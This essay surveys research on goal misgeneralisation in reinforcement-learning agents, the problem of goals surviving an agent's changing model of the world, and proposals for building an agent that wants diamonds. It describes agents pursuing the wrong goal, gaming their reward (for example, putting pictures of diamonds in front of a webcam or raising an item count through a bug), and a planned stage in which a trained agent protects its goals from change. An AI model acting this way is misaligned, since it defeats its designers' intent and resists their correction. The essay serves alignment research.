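Suppose an agent trains in rooms where the purple cube always stands by the window, and it earns reward for fetching the cube. It can tell purple from yellow and can find the window. If someone moves the cube, the agent might look for it or go to the window, because both behaviors earned the same reward in training. An agent can therefore have the intended concept and still tie its goal to another one.

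In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) study *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent in a new situation still acts competently but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. An agent that gets stuck or wanders about has instead lost its skills. To tell these failures apart, the researchers calculate the probability that a path came from a goal-seeking agent rather than from a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid world, this probability was 0.9999 for an agent that walked to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got lost from a new starting point.

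### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles. It earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

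Such an agent still picks up many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, reports that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The trained agent ran straight past coins, so the small difference may come only from avoiding monsters and lava.

When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, Langosco and colleagues' agents went for the coin far more often, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese placed within a region at the top right of a maze, the agents still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

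Features other than location can also coincide with a goal. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. In a third game, the agent earned points by opening chests with keys, which were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

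### Was there a concept of a coin?

The CoinRun agent may not have represented the coin at all. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates of future reward for 950 images and found that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The estimates were highest near the end wall, but when the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 episodes because its policy had simply learned to move right.

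Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for its next move and trained a second policy to decide when to ask. When this policy received the game's images, it asked 11.4% of the time with the coin present and never without it. When it received only the agent's internal activity, it asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the activity contains no information about the coin. However, coins often lay on ledges, so asking there worked well whether or not the policy could detect the coin. A probe of the activity would be a more direct test.

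If they are right, this agent had not learned to distinguish the coin, so changing its goal alone would not have made it seek coins. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied is a clearer case of a goal tied to the wrong concept, because it represented the cheese's position but sometimes went to the corner instead of the cheese.

### How many revealing levels does training need?

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few revealing levels may not be enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. Always going to the corner then lowers an agent's average score by at most 0.01. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so it may stop at such an agent. This argument shows only that the failure is possible, so they also trained agents in three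 grid worlds, with revealing levels making up 0.001% to 10% of the total. To avoid the failure, ordinary training needed about 10% revealing levels in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third.

They also tested a remedy based on *regret*, the best possible score on a level minus the agent's own. An agent that ignores the cheese has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a lot when it is elsewhere. Replaying high-regret levels therefore shows the agent more of the revealing ones. In the corner maze, every version of this method worked when 1% of the levels were revealing. The most advanced version, which also edited levels and was given the best possible score on each, was robust at every share of revealing levels above zero.

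In practice, the program has to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own record. In the game with keys and chests, these estimates were so unreliable that one version of the method did worse than ordinary training. The method also needs the reward to be correct in the rare levels, and it may not be if the designers never thought about cheese outside the corner.

### Predicting what an agent will pursue

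In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether an agent's training alone is enough to predict which features it will pursue. Their agents saw pictures of 8 × 8 mazes. They earned 1 point for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Each goal object was a cross, diamond, plus or ring, coloured black, red or blue. An agent trained to reach a red cross could therefore come to pursue red things, crosses or both.

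The researchers trained 12 agents, one for each object. They then retrained copies of each agent on one of eight red or black objects, which produced 96 more. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. Another 190 agents had a worthless second object in some of their training mazes. The researchers then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, which included green ones and two unfamiliar shapes. The agent played 100 mazes for each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any.

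The agents' choices were consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs predicted the agent's favourite in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties.

Several regularities appeared among the 108 agents that trained without a second object:

- Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence and black, the colour of the maze walls, the weakest. But the balance depended on the object. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red things.
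- Early goals persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still pursued blue things and diamonds.
- A familiar feature got in the way of a new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross became more attracted to red, but much less attracted to crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross.
- Order mattered when the two goals shared a feature. A cross often had much less influence if it came second.

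Brown and Young built a mathematical model that reproduces these effects. In simplified form, every feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on an object raises both until they add up to a target. Each feature also has a strength, which determines its share of the increase. The fitted target is about 1.43, and the strengths are about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. If all values start at zero and features don't affect one another, the results are:

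| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

In the last row, red is already worth 0.81 after the first stage, so the red cross is only about 0.6 short of the target. Red and cross share the increase needed to close this gap, and the cross ends up with less than half the value it has in the first row. Diamonds keep their value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light.

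The full model also lets training on one feature affect the value of another. It has 57 adjustable numbers, which are the same for all 298 agents. The table shows how often three versions correctly predicted which object an agent preferred, again without near-ties. The last column ignores episodes in which the agent reached neither object:

| Version | All outcomes | Only episodes that reached an object |
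|---|---|---|
| Full model | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 87.1% | 78.6% |
| Uses only the last stage | 77.3% | 71.7% |

An agent's whole training history clearly matters, although the order of the stages adds little on average. These figures are for the agents that Brown and Young used to fit the model, but the model's error was only about 1% larger on training histories left out of the fit. When they fitted it to agents with one stage of training, its error on agents with two stages was about half that of a uniform guess.

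The results come from one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single run for each training history. The strengths may be quite different in other settings. For example, Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so colour affected its choice more than shape did.

### Would training on many goals help?

Training on many goals could teach an agent to distinguish features that are confounded when it trains on a single goal. Suppose a maze contains a red cross and a red diamond, and the agent's instruction names one of them. The agent can't use colour to choose between them, so it has to learn about shape. If other mazes contain a red cross and a blue cross, it has to learn about colour too.

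Brown and Young's agents received no instructions and learned one goal after another. Those trained on more features pursued more kinds of object, adding new targets to the old ones instead of becoming more selective. This suggests a risk in training on goals in sequence, but it is little evidence about a goal-conditioned policy that practises many goals together.

There seems to be no direct test of whether more goals reduce goal misgeneralisation when the levels stay the same. Langosco et al. and Abdel Sadek et al. varied the levels. The closest evidence may be Hill et al.'s experiment with made-up names, in which practice at extending names to whole categories changed which concept a new name attached to.

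More goals will help only if they separate the right properties. Suppose everything purple in the training rooms is heavy and everything yellow is light. An agent could then practise hundreds of goals about purple and yellow things while treating "purple" as a word for "heavy". To test whether more goals help, researchers could train agents on one, ten or a hundred goals in these rooms, for the same number of steps, then offer them a purple cube that is light and a yellow cube that is heavy, and ask for the purple one. If the agents trained on more goals chose the purple cube more often, the variety of goals would be helping by itself. If they didn't, designers would still have to find and break each accidental link between properties.

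### When the agent's ontology changes

Even a goal that attaches to the right concept can lose its meaning later, if the agent replaces that concept with better ones. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, so it could no longer use the goal to tell which states are good.

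De Blanc's solution is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one, and then apply the old goal to the translation. A program searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that lets each model reproduce the other's predictions. To test a candidate, the program translates a state of the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back. The closer this result is to the new model's own prediction, the better the translation. The program also checks that matching states produce the same observations.

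De Blanc's example is an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It believes the corridor has four cells and then discovers that it has five. In the best of ten searches, the program found this translation:

| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model | Value for the goal "right-hand end" | Value for the goal "cell 2" |
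|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should therefore go to cell 5, as expected. A step right from cell 4 is also translated correctly. Cell 4 becomes old cell 3, the step leads to old cell 4, and old cell 4 becomes new cell 5. The translation is less accurate in the middle of the corridor. A step right from cell 2 actually leads to cell 3, but the translated prediction gives cell 3 only a 28% chance and cell 4 a 72% chance.

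The example is easy because the agent can see when it has reached its goal. The last column applies the same translation to a goal in the middle of the corridor, which gives cell 3 half the value of cell 2. It is unclear whether the designer wanted this.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. The search can also settle on a poor translation, so de Blanc ran it several times. The method compares only how states behave and what the agent observes in them, so it can't distinguish two things that behave and look the same in the old model, even if the goal depends on the difference.

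### Building an agent that wants diamonds

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) poses a harder version of the problem, which is to write a program that would make as much diamond as physically possible, given almost unlimited computing power. He chose diamond because it has a precise definition, so the difficulty can't come from the vagueness of human values. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons.

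Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website about AI alignment and mathematics, shows how a simple attempt to specify a goal could fail. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about what is inside them. They build an agent that can represent only worlds made of indivisible atoms, and tell it to maximise the amount of diamond, defined as carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. When the agent gets evidence of protons and neutrons, it can't conclude that atoms have parts. The simplest explanation it can represent is that a giant computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside the simulation, and would ignore the real ones.

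De Blanc's method wouldn't help this agent, because the agent never adopts the better model. An agent that did adopt it would still face borderline cases. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Yudkowsky's definition counts it as carbon, but programmers who had never heard of neutrons could not have decided in advance whether to count it.

A commenter on the Arbital article objects that the example makes the problem look stranger than it is, because nobody would specify a complicated goal by pointing to parts of a hand-written model. If an agent can learn from experience what the word "programmer" refers to, the commenter argues, its idea of a programmer should adjust along with its beliefs about physics.

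### Training a diamond concept into an agent's motives

Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, proposes to rely on learning in this way. The aim is an agent that makes a great deal of diamond, not the greatest possible amount, which Turner considers an unnatural goal for a trained agent. The plan has four stages:

1. The agent learns to predict large amounts of data and to imitate people, so that it acquires a humanlike concept of diamond before it has any reward.
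2. It earns reward for approaching diamonds and a penalty for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects. The designers can examine its internal activity and choose scenes in which only the diamond concept separates reward from penalty.
3. It solves harder and harder tasks, such as mazes and chess games, with a diamond at the end of each. The diamond concept therefore keeps earning reward while the agent learns more advanced ones.
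4. Once it understands its own training, it protects its interest in diamonds, because losing that interest would lead to fewer diamonds.

Turner uses the term "shard" for a motive that becomes active in certain situations, and expects the agent to have several, including some for power and for winning games. The agent doesn't need an exact definition of diamond, because it would steer towards typical examples.

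The maze experiments offer some support for the second and third stages. The sapphires and chairs play the same role as cheese outside the corner, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues' results suggest that such cases teach the intended goal if they are common enough. Brown and Young found that early goals persist and hold back later ones, much as Turner hopes the diamond concept will. But if the agent first became attracted to shininess, the same effect would hold back its interest in diamonds. Brown and Young's networks also had only 4.8 million weights, and a commenter on Turner's post suspects that early training matters less in very large networks because each update changes them less.

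The discussion of *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* also covers the objection that the agent would end up with goals such as being near diamonds or collecting glittering things. Turner agrees that this is one of the main ways the plan could fail, but expects that fairly simple changes to the training would prevent it, and sees no reason why such goals would replace the diamond goal.

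A second objection concerns the fourth stage, when an agent reflects on its conflicting motives. The strongest motive need not win, just as a person may enjoy mocking rivals but decide on reflection that it is wrong. Turner replies that an agent that chooses plans mainly by how many diamonds they produce would reject a plan to stop caring about diamonds. One commenter doubts this because curiosity or the pursuit of power might be the motives most closely tied to reflection, and could decide the outcome. *Shard theory alignment requires magic* also describes timing as an unsolved problem, since the right motive has to form before the agent fixes its values.

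The second objection is hard to test with current evidence because none of the maze agents reflected on their goals. Turner also leaves the ontological problem open. An agent that believes it is a robot may want to be near diamonds, but if it discovers that it is a program running on many computers, it is unclear what "near" would mean.

### A diamond count and a concept of diamond

DreamerV3's diamond reward avoided all of this because it depended on an item count in Minecraft. In the game, a diamond is whatever the program labels as one, so nothing the agent could learn about the game's physics would show that the count was wrong.

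De Blanc notes that any goal defined by an agent's inputs has this advantage, because the inputs stay the same when the ontology changes. But the agent then has no reason to care how those inputs come about. An agent that wanted a higher diamond count would value raising the count through a software bug as much as finding a real diamond. Similarly, the Arbital article points out that an agent rewarded for seeing diamonds through a webcam could put pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam.

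For an agent's concept of diamond to still apply after its model of physics improves, the concept has to refer to something beyond the agent's input. An agent might at first recognise diamonds as hard, clear stones, then learn that they consist of carbon, and later that carbon atoms have parts. At each step it would have to find what in the new model corresponds to the stones it was seeking, and decide whether cases its old concept did not cover, such as stones made of carbon-14, count as diamond.

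A modified version of Minecraft could test a simple case. Two kinds of stone would look the same and add equally to the diamond count, but only one would be hard enough to make tools. The agent would first train with the hard kind alone. It would then get a way to examine the stones' parts and learn, without reward, to predict which were hard. If it kept collecting both kinds, its goal was probably tied to the count or to the stones' appearance. If it started leaving the soft ones behind, its goal would now depend on a distinction it could not make when it learned the goal.
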